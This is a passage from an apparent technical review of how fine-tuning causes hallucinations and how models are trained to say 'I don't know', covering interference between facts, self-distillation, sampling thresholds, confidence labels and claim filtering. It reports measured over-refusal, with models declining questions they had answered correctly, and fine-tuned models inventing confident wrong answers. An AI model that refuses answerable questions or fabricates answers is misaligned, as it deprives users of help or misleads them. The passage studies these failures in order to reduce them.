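In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) returned to the loss of existing knowledge. They trained a small base model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts from EntityQuestions, then tested it on other HighlyKnown facts held out of training.

Accuracy on the held-out facts rose to 93% in the first epoch or two, while the model learned the question format. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When the researchers left out the unknown facts, accuracy didn't fall like this, so fine-tuning alone wasn't the cause.

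They found that *self-distillation* prevents most of the loss. It takes three steps:

1. Train the model for one epoch on known facts only, so that it learns the format.
2. Save a frozen copy of this model as the "teacher".
3. Continue training on known and unknown facts together, with a penalty whenever the model's probabilities for the next word move away from the teacher's.

The model can still learn a new answer, but it has a reason to leave its other predictions alone.

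| Training | Held-out known facts answered correctly | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | 95.8% | None offered |
| Known and unknown facts, ordinary SFT | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Known and unknown facts, updating only the attention layers | 93.1% | 1.0% |
| Known and unknown facts, self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

With self-distillation, accuracy ended only about 2 points below its 93% peak. Updating only the attention layers, which pass information between words, also protected the old facts, but by preventing the model from learning new ones. That is fine for a developer who wants to teach the model a format but not the facts in the examples.

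Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. They scored 85–86% on held-out facts after ordinary SFT, compared with about 95% after self-distillation.

Accuracy fell more on less secure facts. In the small model, accuracy on MaybeKnown facts fell from about 64% to 43%. Ordinary SFT left accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts at about 14%, close to where it started, but training only on HighlyKnown facts cut it to 4–5%. So a dataset that perfectly matches what the model knows can still make it worse at recalling facts that it barely knows. This fits Gekhman and colleagues' finding that HighlyKnown examples alone are not the best choice.

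Kaplan and colleagues also trained on 15,000 examples from Alpaca's instruction data, which includes facts only incidentally. With ordinary SFT, factual accuracy ended 7.4 points below the highest level in any of their runs, compared with 1.7 points for self-distillation. But the SFT model lost only 2.6 points from its own starting point, or about six answers on a test of 229 questions. Everyday instruction data therefore seems to do much less harm than the laboratory version, where half of the examples were unknown.

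### Made-up places and random identifiers

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations for why learning one fact would damage a model's knowledge of another. The model might learn to answer regardless of what it knows, as the imitation argument suggests. It might run out of capacity and overwrite old facts. Or new facts might interfere with old ones that the model represents in a similar way.

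To tell these apart, they taught the model which countries a set of invented places were in. Some places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question wording and the countries were the same for both kinds of name, and the model learned all the new facts in both cases.

After the researchers trained the model on a million new facts about places with name-like labels, its accuracy on real places it had known fell by 39 points. With random identifiers instead of names, accuracy fell by 0 to 4 points, however many identifiers the researchers added. A shortage of room in the model can't explain this difference, because a million identifiers should take up at least as much space as a million names.

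The answers hardly mattered. Kaplan and colleagues replaced the real countries with invented ones and then with random labels, and the loss stayed at 38–41 points for name-like places and 4 for identifiers. They also made hybrids by swapping one or two pieces of each invented name for pieces of identifiers. With 10,000 facts, the losses lined up with how closely the original model's internal representation of the names resembled that of real cities:

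| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities (1 = identical direction) | Accuracy lost on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like places | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

### How one fact can disturb another

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified model of memory. Each subject $x$, such as Milan, has a list of numbers $k_x$ that represents it, called its *key*. Each possible answer $y$, such as Italy, has its own list $u_y$. A single matrix $W$ stores all the facts, and the score of answer $y$ for subject $x$ is

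$$s_y(x)=u_y^{\top}Wk_x.$$

The model gives the answer with the highest score. One training step on a new fact, with subject $x_j$ and answer $a_j$, changes $W$ slightly, and this also changes the scores for an old subject $x_h$ by

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\;u_{a_j}-\bar u_j\rangle\cdot\langle k_{x_j},\;k_{x_h}\rangle.$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the step, $\bar u_j$ is the average of the answers' lists weighted by the model's current predictions, and the angle brackets measure how similar two lists are. The last factor compares the two subjects' keys. When the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, it also becomes slightly more likely to answer that Milan is in Greece, because the two keys are similar. A single update like this has no visible effect, but after thousands of them the model may rank some other country above Italy as Milan's location.

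The account also predicts that a fact is easier to lose when its correct answer initially scored only slightly higher than competing answers, which fits the larger losses among MaybeKnown facts. It explains why penalizing changes to the model's weights worked much less well than self-distillation. The penalty limits all weight changes equally, while self-distillation limits changes in the scores of competing answers, where the damage occurs.

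Similarity to real cities predicts which names will do more harm, but not how much more. The random identifiers had a similarity of 0.45, not far from 0.71, yet the losses at a million facts differed about tenfold.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that the harm from training on unknown facts depends on how questions are worded. They invented 3,000 people, taught a base model facts about 2,000 of them, and then fine-tuned it on various mixtures of known and unknown facts. Training on unknown facts reduced accuracy by about 17–19% on tasks worded like the training questions, whether or not they meant the same thing, and by only 6–7% on tasks worded differently. It also reduced the model's attention to the person's name in the question. A model that mostly ignores the name will tend to give an answer that fits the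 type of question rather than the person.

### Are the old facts erased or hidden?

A model may still know a fact that it gets wrong after training. Dang and colleagues trained a model first on unknown facts only, then on known ones, which made up the last 20% of the data. This brought accuracy close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and it helped even with kinds of fact that the final batch didn't cover. Mixing the same known examples in at random worked less well. The model can't have relearned the facts it seemed to have lost from a batch that didn't include them, so it must have kept many of them.

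Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found that forgotten facts partly returned without any such help. They trained a model on two sets of invented biographies, then on new people whose answers came from the same range as one set but not the other. The model's recall of the other set collapsed, partly recovered as training on the new people continued, and then slowly declined without recovering again.

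Palit and colleagues trace the collapse to a shift that affects all the facts in the same way. Early in training, the model becomes more likely to give the kind of answer that is common in the new data, whatever the question. The model still has the old facts, and the shift shrinks once it has learned the new facts individually. The slow decline comes from separate changes to each fact, which build up. When they drew the new answers from the whole range of possible answers, only the slow decline occurred. This setup is closer to Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, where the new places were spread evenly over many countries.

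The shared shift looks a lot like Kang and colleagues' blind guess, but extended to questions the model could have answered. If so, habit and interference are less separate than Kaplan and colleagues' three-way comparison suggests, because part of the interference would be the model learning what answers usually look like.

*Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning on a specialist subject, a model's score on TriviaQA fell from 65% to 44%, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests held steady. The model may still have recognised facts it no longer produced unaided. But the tests cover different facts, so the comparison is only suggestive.

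### Does a habit of answering spread?

Kaplan and colleagues argue that a learned habit of answering doesn't easily explain the results of their place-name experiment. In both versions, the model trained on confident answers to questions it couldn't have answered. If that training teaches a model to answer regardless of what it knows, the random identifiers should have done as much damage as the names, but they did less.

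This is a good argument that the habit doesn't explain *forgetting*, but it's much weaker evidence that the habit doesn't exist. Kaplan and colleagues, like Gekhman and colleagues, count an error as a hallucination only if the model answered the question correctly before fine-tuning. A model could learn to name a country for every place it has never heard of and still put Milan in Italy, and this definition wouldn't count its guesses as hallucinations. Kang and colleagues' account predicts this behavior, since the model falls back on a blind guess only as questions become unfamiliar. The identifiers are also so odd that a model might learn to guess only about them.

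To settle it, someone would have to train a model on the identifiers, ask it about real places that it never knew, and see whether it still says "I don't know". The model would need to refuse such questions before this training, because a base model that has only trained on answers can't show a drop in refusals.

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *SEAT*, come closest. They started with two chat models that already admitted ignorance when appropriate, and fine-tuned them on new facts, either invented or taken from recent news. They then asked questions that neither model could have answered. After ordinary full fine-tuning, human judges found no admissions of ignorance at all, for either model on any of the three datasets. One question asked whose death Kevin Farrell had announced on April 21, 2025. The original model said it had no information about this. The fine-tuned one replied, "The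 death of a 14-year-old boy." (It was Pope Francis.)

Here the model lost a way of responding rather than a fact that new ones could overwrite, so interference between facts can't be the whole explanation. However, the main comparison doesn't include models trained only on facts they already knew, so it can't show whether the unfamiliar answers caused the loss or whether training on any short, confident answers would have done the same.

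There is reason to suspect the latter. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned three chat models on short answers about new facts. Scores on tests that require a written reply, such as following instructions or solving maths problems, fell by 35 points on average. Scores on MMLU, which they measured by the probability the model gave to each option, barely moved. The typical reply to an instruction shrank from 190 words to 20. When asked for a letter to a friend, one model wrote a single sentence. Here too, the models learned a style of replying and applied it well beyond the training questions. But this experiment also didn't include a version with only known facts.

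Training on answers a model already knows can also make it overconfident. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) measured the confidence of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on multiple-choice questions. The model's confidence rose faster than its accuracy when it trained on known questions, but the two rose together when it trained on unknown ones. This complicates the simple version of the imitation argument, in which known answers are safe. However, being too sure of a multiple-choice option is different from inventing an answer when refusal is possible.

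The present evidence suggests that the two explanations mostly account for different errors. Interference explains much of the loss of facts that a model once knew, and Kaplan and colleagues' graded names strongly support this. For facts that a model never knew, Kang and colleagues' experiments are more informative, because the researchers changed only the target responses and the model's guesses changed to match.

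The remedies differ accordingly. To preserve refusals, Shen and colleagues froze most of the model's parameters. They also swapped names in training questions for made-up ones and penalised the model when its replies to these questions departed from the original model's. Models trained this way admitted ignorance in at least 95% of cases. Both this method and self-distillation keep a model close to an earlier version of itself, so they can only preserve refusals that the earlier version already makes. Kaplan and colleagues' teacher model had trained only on questions with answers, so it gives its student no example of "I don't know" to follow.

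## How can a model be trained to say "I don't know" to what it does not know?

Kang and colleagues taught a model to refuse unfamiliar questions by replacing the target responses with "I don't know". To do this for thousands of questions, a developer has to find out which ones the model can't answer. Software usually puts the questions to the model and chooses each target response based on the results. Researchers developed this method in 2023 and 2024, on models that are weak by today's standards, and much of the later work on refusals builds on it.

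### Sorting questions by sampling

The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Collect factual questions that have short reference answers.
2. Put each question to the model several times, often ten, with some randomness in the choice of words so that the replies can differ.
3. Compare each reply with the reference answer and count the right ones.
4. Set a threshold. A question counts as known if the share of right replies reaches it, and as unknown otherwise.
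5. Use a correct answer as the target response to a known question, and a refusal as the target response to an unknown one.
6. Fine-tune the model on these questions and target responses.

Suppose a model gets the year of Farrenc's death right in six replies out of ten. Yang and colleagues count a question as known if at least one reply in ten is right. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, require all ten. The same six replies can therefore lead to opposite target responses:

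| Right replies needed | Label | Target response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 (Yang and colleagues) | Known | "Louise Farrenc died in 1875." |
| 5 in 10 | Known | "Louise Farrenc died in 1875." |
| 7 in 10 | Unknown | "I don't know." |
| 10 in 10 (Cheng and colleagues) | Unknown | "I don't know." |

The right threshold depends on how bad wrong answers are. Under the earlier scoring scheme, where a right answer earns 1 point, a threshold of 10% suits a developer who would deduct only a ninth of a point for a wrong answer. No finite penalty would justify a threshold of 100%.

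This calculation treats the share of right replies as the chance that the finished assistant will be right. That holds only if the assistant also picks its replies at random. If it always gives its most likely reply, and 1875 came up six times in ten, it will probably say 1875 every time.

Ten replies are also a small sample. A model that answers a question correctly 90% of the time will get all ten replies right only 35% of the time, so the strict rule will usually assign a refusal to such a question.

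### Bare refusals

Cheng and colleagues applied the strict rule to the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, using questions from TriviaQA. The target response was one of the model's own correct replies if the question was known, and otherwise a fixed sentence with the words "beyond the scope of my knowledge".

By this rule, 45% of the 11,313 test questions counted as known. After fine-tuning, the model answered about 35% of the questions and got 17% of those answers wrong. It refused 84% of the unknown questions, but also 43% of the known ones, which it had answered correctly ten times out of ten before fine-tuning.

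Their main score, the *truthful rate*, is the share of all questions that the model either answers correctly or rightly refuses to answer. It was 66.9% when they only instructed the model to admit ignorance, and 74.8% after fine-tuning. A model that refused everything would have scored 55%. On Natural Questions, where the original model knew only 25% of the answers, refusing everything would have scored 75%, while the best of their trained models scored 72%. A high truthful rate on hard questions may therefore just mean that the model refuses a lot.

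After a first round of SFT, they also trained the model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. On TriviaQA, it then gave 39 right answers per 100 questions, compared with 29 after SFT alone, but its correct refusals fell from 46 to 39.

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked a base model each training question only once. In one version of their method, they replaced the training answer with a refusal for every question the model got wrong. The results below are for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, with test questions on the same subjects as the training questions.

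| Training | Questions answered | Right answers per 100 questions | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 41.5 | 58.5 |
| Correct answers to all questions | 100% | 66.5 | 33.5 |
| Refusals for questions the base model got wrong | 44% | 38.3 | 5.7 |

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the refusals cut the share of given answers that were wrong from 33% to 13%. But they removed as many right answers as wrong ones, about 28 of each per 100 questions. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

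Much of this loss probably comes from testing the model before fine-tuning. The base model got 42% of the questions right, and the model trained on labels from that test answered 44%. After ordinary fine-tuning, the same model got many more right. But some of those extra right answers may have been lucky guesses, since a question like "What is the native language of Joseph Conombo?" (French) has few plausible answers.

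A separate problem is that the wording of these refusals can make them false. Zhang and colleagues used 16 stock phrases, including "There is much debate" and "It is impossible to know", most of which describe what people know rather than what the model knows. When they asked the trained model where Hippolyte Le Bas died, it replied that it was impossible to know. This avoided naming the wrong city but was still false, because he is known to have died in Paris.

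### Hedges and stated confidence

The main version of R-Tuning keeps the correct answer to every question in the training data. It then adds a question about whether the model is sure, and the target response ends with "I am sure" if the base model got the original question right or "I am unsure" if it did not. The user gets an answer with a warning if the model is unsure, and the developer can choose how much confidence to require before showing an answer.

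Zhang and colleagues scored this version by *average precision*. They ranked the answers from most to least confident and calculated

$$AP=\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\bigl(R(k+1)-R(k)\bigr)P(k),$$

where $n$ is the number of answers, $P(k)$ is the share of the top $k$ answers that are right, and $R(k)$ is the share of all the right answers that appear in the top $k$. The score is high when right answers come before wrong ones. For the 13-billion-parameter model, it was 68.9% on MMLU, compared with 51.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. On ParaRel the two were almost equal, at 94.4% and 94.0%.

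This version keeps the correct answers, so it still trains the model on facts it doesn't know, with the risks seen in the earlier experiments. The researchers trained for only one epoch, which probably limited the harm.

Yang and colleagues put the expression of confidence before the answer. They trained the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on 8,000 TriviaQA questions and compared several target responses. If none of the ten sampled replies was right, the model always learned to refuse. The methods differed in what they did with a question like the one about Farrenc, where six out of ten were right:

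- **Bare answer:** the target response gives the year.
- **Confidence in words:** the year follows a phrase, which ranges from "I'm really not sure about this, but" to "I'm absolutely certain that".
- **Confidence as a number:** the model says that it is about 60% confident, then gives the year.
- **Mixed copies:** the question appears ten times in the training data, six times with the year and four times with a refusal.

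| Training | Unknown questions refused (prudence) | Known questions refused (over-conservativeness) | Honesty score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 50.0% | 73.7% |
| None, but the prompt permits refusal | 33.8% | 12.5% | 60.6% | 64.7% |
| Correct answers to all questions | 0% | 0% | 50.0% | 71.5% |
| Bare answer or refusal | 47.7% | 9.9% | 68.9% | 71.3% |
| Confidence in words | 58.9% | 10.7% | 74.1% | 73.3% |
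| Confidence as a number | 61.1% | 12.4% | 74.4% | 69.8% |
| Mixed copies | 67.7% | 15.9% | 75.9% | 68.9% |

Accuracy here is the share of all questions for which the reply contains the right answer, even if it also contains words of refusal.

All three methods that recorded degrees of knowledge did better on honesty than the one that recorded only known or unknown. Yang and colleagues suggest that the finer detail helps the model learn where its knowledge ends. Stating confidence in words looks like the best compromise, since it barely reduced accuracy. Training on mixed copies would suit a developer who cares more about avoiding wrong answers.

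The differences were larger on 1,000 questions asking who wrote a given scientific paper from 2023, which the model could not have known. The model trained on bare answers and refusals declined only 34% of these. The figure was 80% with confidence in words, 86% with mixed copies and 87% with confidence as a number. On 1,000 easy questions that the original model had answered correctly, none of these methods made the model refuse more than 10% of the time. The model trained on correct answers to everything never refused, but it got 12% of the easy questions wrong.

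The researchers also raised the threshold for the bare method. As expected, the model refused more of both the unknown and the known questions.

If the model sometimes gets a question right, a hedged answer gives the user a lead to check, which a bare refusal does not. Stating confidence as a number is more precise than using a phrase, but it helps only if answers marked "60% confident" are right about 60% of the time. Yang and colleagues checked only whether a reply contained the right answer or a refusal, not whether its stated confidence was accurate. If the model has never produced the right answer, even a hedged guess is likely to mislead, and a refusal is the better target response.

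Labels like these are still used. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) lists two methods from 2025 that train models to add "sure" or "unsure" after an answer, so that the developer can reject answers marked "unsure".

The instruction in the prompt may matter as much as the target response. Yang and colleagues told the model in both training and testing that it could decline. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which half of the training prompts included an instruction to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers left this instruction out of the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. They recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that a developer gives an assistant before the user's first message. That works for the developer's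 own product, but a model that declines only when told it may has barely learned to do so on its own.

### Questions from the model's own training text

Meta applied the idea to its Llama 3 models, the largest of which has 405 billion parameters. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the aim was for later training to teach the model to "know what it knows" instead of adding knowledge. Meta's method works like this:

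1. Take a passage from the text that the base model trained on.
2. Have Llama 3 write a factual question about the passage.
3. Sample several replies to the question from Llama 3.
4. Have Llama 3 grade the replies for correctness, using the passage as the reference.
5. Have it also grade how informative they are.
6. If the replies are consistently informative and wrong, have Llama 3 write a refusal for that question.

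Meta could produce such examples in bulk because no person has to write a question or look up an answer. The test for informativeness presumably keeps the software from treating vague replies as hallucinations. Meta gives no figure for "consistently", whereas the other studies set a threshold.

A weakness of this method is that the passage itself may be wrong. Meta acknowledges that the training text is not always factually correct, so it also collected a limited set of labelled examples on sensitive topics where false or contradictory statements are common.

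### Lucky guesses

A low threshold counts some guesses as knowledge. Suppose a model can narrow the year of Farrenc's death down to 50 equally likely options. In ten tries, it has an 18% chance of giving the right year at least once, and Yang and colleagues' rule would then count the question as known. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guesses at random has a 94% chance of giving at least one right answer in ten tries.

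Their data also show that whether a model seems to know an answer depends heavily on the number of tries. They chose the 8,000 training questions so that the model's most likely reply was right for half of them and wrong for the other half. Yet they say the model could hardly have known the answers to only around 25% of the questions. So for roughly another quarter, the most likely reply was wrong but at least one of the ten samples was apparently right. Some of those right answers will be facts the model half remembers, and others will be lucky guesses.

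Drawing more samples doesn't solve this. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 replies to each of about 1,700 hard questions from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On average, at least one reply was right for 44% of the questions, but the most likely reply was right for only 21%. The researchers suggest that some of the right replies were guesses. SLiCK has the same weakness because it also counts a single right reply as knowledge.

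Guesses tend to vary, and Zhang and colleagues used this to sort questions without comparing the replies to a reference answer. They sampled ten replies and computed the *entropy*

$$u=-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the share of replies that give answer $j$. Ten identical replies score 0 and ten different ones score 2.3. If six replies say 1875 and the other four each name a different year, the score is 1.2. The half of the questions with the highest scores got the label "unsure".

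On ParaRel, this sorted the answers slightly better than checking one reply against the reference (95.4% average precision against 94.4%, for the largest model). On MMLU it did somewhat worse, at 66.0% against 68.9%. But a model that makes the same mistake ten times also scores 0, so the method labels that mistake "sure". And because the method always labels half the questions "unsure", it would train a model that knew 80% of the answers to say it was unsure of many of them.

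### Mistakes in grading and changes of wording

Cheng and colleagues counted a reply as right if it contained the reference answer. This kind of matching agrees with human graders about 90% of the time on TriviaQA. Even rare errors matter under a strict threshold: if matching missed one right reply in 20 at random, a model that always answered correctly would get ten out of ten only 60% of the time. In practice, the errors probably cluster on particular questions, for example when the model uses a spelling that isn't in the reference list.

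Software also has to detect refusals. Yang and colleagues searched for phrases such as "not familiar with" and "however, i must point out", but the second could easily appear in a reply that answers the question.

Language-model graders help when a correct answer is spelled or worded differently from the reference answer. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), graders based on Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed 98.2% of the time. But two graders can agree and both be wrong if the reference answer is wrong. TriviaQA asks whether Thomas Edison was afraid of the dark and gives "True" as the answer, although Yang and colleagues say there is no conclusive evidence either way. A model that correctly replied that there was no conclusive evidence would be marked wrong and then trained to refuse.

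In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), the grader has a separate label for questions whose reference answer is wrong. A developer could send questions with this label to a person, or at least leave them out of the training data.

A model may also answer a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another, as Yang and colleagues warn. Calderon and colleagues compared wording close to the source text with more natural wording, in 104 statistical tests across 13 models, and found no significant difference. Both can be true, because rewording can help on some questions and hurt on others without changing the overall results. A label based on a single wording may therefore be wrong for a particular question, even if the dataset as a whole gives a fair picture of what the model knows.

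The direction of the question matters more. A model may be able to say where Oasis played their first gig (the Boardwalk club) but not which famous band played its first gig there. For facts it had stored, GPT-5 answered 83% of questions asked in the same direction as the source text and 74% of those asked in reverse. If a developer tests only questions in the source's direction, the label may not hold for the reverse questions.

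### Labels that go out of date

The labels describe what one version of one model knows and doesn't know. Cheng and colleagues showed this by fine-tuning their Llama 2 model on labels from two other models of about the same size. All figures are percentages of the same test questions.

| Model that supplied the labels | Right answers | Unknown questions refused | Known questions refused | Wrong answers |
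|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 itself | 28.6 | 46.2 | 19.2 | 6.0 |
| Mistral | 18.4 | 50.7 | 27.7 | 3.3 |
| Baichuan 2 | 8.9 | 53.1 | 36.4 | 1.7 |

With Baichuan 2's labels, the model refused about 80% of the questions it knew the answers to. The mismatch in knowledge explains only part of this, because both borrowed datasets contained many refusals, and training on more refusals makes a model refuse more often. To separate the two causes, the researchers would have needed datasets with equal numbers of refusals.

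Labels can also go out of date while the same model trains. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) describes fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on the MMLU questions it already answered most reliably. The model got better at 69% of the questions it had got right less than half the time. Many of these gains may have been too small to change a label, but the model would no longer need to refuse some questions that it should have refused at the start. The paper describes outdated labels as a major cause of over-refusal. They would also help explain why Zhang and colleagues' model refused so many questions that it could have learned to answer.

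One remedy is to retest the model as it learns. *REIN* (2026) does this during reinforcement learning by sampling a group of replies from the current model and penalising a refusal if any other reply in the group is right. The method still depends on the size of the group and on how the software picks words, and the paper describes the result as an estimate relative to the current model. Like the lenient threshold, the method can also count a lucky guess as knowledge.

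*KARL* (2026) argues more broadly that SFT on refusals teaches a model to memorise particular patterns of refusal, and that developers have to repeat the extensive testing for every new model. The point about testing is hard to dispute. The point about memorisation is too strong as a general claim, because models trained with Yang and colleagues' best methods refused most of the questions about 2023 papers, which differed from the trivia used in training.

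Later fine-tuning can also erode a model's ability to refuse, according to evidence cited in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026). The order of training matters too when a model has to learn both refusals for lack of knowledge and safety refusals. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), researchers taught models the two kinds one after the other. Teaching safety refusals first substantially reduced the models' general ability and factual accuracy. Teaching knowledge refusals first preserved ability and accuracy, and the models still learned both kinds of refusal.

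### Facts that are stored but not recalled

So far, "unknown" has meant that the model fails when asked for a fact. The model may never have learned the fact, or it may have learned it but be unable to retrieve it. Calderon and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers showed it the source text up to the point where the answer appeared, then had it either continue the text or answer a question about what came next. To test whether it could recall the fact, they asked four questions without the source text, two in each direction. They sampled eight replies to each. A fact counted as stored if more than half of the gradable replies were right on at least one of the tasks with the source text, and as recalled if more than half were right on each of the four questions without it.

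GPT-5 and Google's Gemini-3-Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but when they had to answer immediately, they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them. When they wrote out intermediate steps before answering, they failed to recall only 11–12% of the facts.

In models designed for thinking, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they had not stored. This suggests that thinking mainly helps a model retrieve a fact rather than work it out from others.

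The source text might also help a model guess, making it seem to store more facts than it does. The researchers tried to prevent this by choosing answers that were hard to guess and by not letting the models think during that test. They also set a high bar for recall, failing any model that could answer in only one direction.

The right label for a question therefore depends on how the assistant will work in use. If the software samples immediate replies but the finished assistant can think first, some of the "I don't know" labels will cover questions that the assistant could have answered. Worse, a model that learns to refuse at once may never start the thinking that would have produced the answer. Developers can guard against this by letting the model think during the test if it will be able to think in use.

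This matters most for obscure facts. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited. But it could directly recall only 63% of the obscure facts it had stored, compared with 85% of the popular ones. A model that can't easily recall Farrenc's date may still have stored it.

The models in the original refusal studies were much smaller and had probably stored fewer facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the 1-billion-parameter model had failed to store 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter model. Meta's method is a special case at any model size, because all its questions come from text that the model trained on. Llama 3 had therefore probably stored some of the facts that it learned to refuse to give.

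Gekhman and colleagues looked for facts that smaller models encode internally but fail to state even after many attempts. They trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activations to tell right answers from wrong ones. For each fact, they paired right answers with wrong ones and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which the classifier scored the right answer higher. Measured this way, knowledge was on average 40% higher than under the best measure based on the model's output probabilities, with gaps ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

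One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Ten samples would include "Volvo" only about 11% of the time, so the question would usually count as unknown even under the most lenient threshold. The classifier still ranked both acceptable answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above every wrong one.

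For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer first even though none of the 1,000 sampled replies contained it and the researchers had to add it to the list. This is good evidence that the model had some information about the answer, but recognising a supplied answer is easier than producing it.

Under Yang and colleagues' definition, a model should say "I don't know" to such a question, because they judge knowledge by what the model can answer. The user is also better off with a refusal than with the wrong answer "BMW". But the developer should treat the "I don't know" label as temporary, since a better prompt, more thinking or further training might lead the model to state the fact. If honesty means reporting everything the model has stored, sampling more replies cannot establish whether a refusal is honest.

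### What the annotator still does

With sampling, annotators use their knowledge to grade the model's replies instead of writing them. In the earlier example of the plaque in an annotator's home village, the annotator knows the year and the model doesn't. The annotator can now supply the year as the reference answer, and when the model gets it wrong in all ten replies, the software writes the refusal. The model therefore never trains on a year it has no way of knowing.

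The question about the dishwasher fault code is harder because the annotator doesn't know the answer and so can't supply a reference. If the model gives the same explanation ten times, the annotator has a reason to ask a repair technician before writing "I don't know". Agreement doesn't prove that the explanation is right, but it can help decide which questions to send to an expert.

People also have to check the reference answers, especially when the grader flags one as wrong or when the replies are close to the threshold. A question about the current population of Paraguay needs a date, because its reference answer will go out of date. People also have to choose the threshold, which should be higher for questions about drug doses than for trivia.

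The wording of a refusal affects whether it is true. "I don't know when Louise Farrenc died" is true if the model lacks the date, but "The date of her death is unknown" is false regardless of what the model knows. Annotators can write varied refusals that claim only that the model doesn't know. They also still write the target responses to unanswerable questions.

This testing is fairly cheap for short answers. Calderon and colleagues estimate that a full test of a leading model on their 2,150 facts costs about $500, and less with fewer samples. Longer replies are harder to test because the developer would have to check each claim separately.

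## Can an answer be kept and only its unknown parts removed?

A good reply to "Tell me about Louise Farrenc" would say that she was a French composer, taught piano at the Paris Conservatoire, wrote three symphonies and died in 1875. A model may know the first two facts but not the year. A developer who labels the whole question as either known or unknown will then mislabel part of the reply.

Long replies usually mix true and false claims. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had people check ChatGPT's biographies against Wikipedia. The average biography contained about 35 *atomic facts*, short statements that each give one piece of information. About 40% of sentences contained both supported and unsupported facts.

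A developer could therefore sort the claims in a reply instead of sorting the questions. In *Stick to What You Know*, Arthur Becker, Jakob Kemmler and colleagues compared four ways to do this, applying each to 3,468 English prompts and replies from OpenAssistant, the dataset that LAION's volunteers wrote.

| Method | Starting reply | Claims it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | The model's own | All of them |
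| Evidence Rewrite | The model's own, expanded | Those that Wikipedia supports |
| UNIT-cut | The human's | Those the model finds likely |
| Recall Rewrite | The human's | Those the model can recall when asked |

### Starting from the model's own reply

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found in *FLAME* that training a model on more accurate replies can make it less accurate, contrary to their initial assumption. They had the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 write biographies with and without retrieved documents, then trained it separately on each set. The documents raised the share of supported facts in the biographies from 39% to 55%. But the model trained on the document-based biographies scored 35.7% when it wrote without documents, slightly below the 37.9% of the model trained on those written without them. When they trained the model to prefer the document-based biographies to the others, its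 score fell to 23.5%.

The remedy, FLAME, first uses a model to identify which prompts need a factual reply. "Please give me a brief history of coffee" needs one, but a request for a story about a pig on the moon does not. FLAME then pairs the factual prompts with replies that the base model wrote after seeing five human examples, and keeps the human replies for the other prompts. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, this raised the share of supported facts in biographies from 44.7% to 49.5%. The average biography lost about one true fact and seven false ones.

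FLAME treats everything the model writes as known, including its mistakes. It also loses facts from the human's answer that the model knows but didn't mention. Becker and colleagues designed Evidence Rewrite to remove the mistakes. The base model writes a reply and then a version twice as long. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini splits the longer version into claims, checks each against passages from Wikipedia, and writes a new reply from the supported ones, which can still include lucky guesses. If too little is left, it writes a refusal.

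A model's internal activations may be a better filter than outside evidence. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) describes training models on their own long replies after removing claims that seemed false, judging by the model's activations. In the settings studied, this produced more factual models than training on reference replies or on the model's own replies filtered against documents.

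### Cutting claims from the human reply

UNIT-cut comes from Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*. It starts from the human reply and estimates how familiar each claim is from the probabilities that the model gives to its words. For each word, a second model sorts the likeliest alternatives by whether they would keep the claim's meaning, contradict it or do neither. The word's score is

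$$\frac{P(\text{same meaning})}{P(\text{same meaning})+P(\text{contradiction})}.$$

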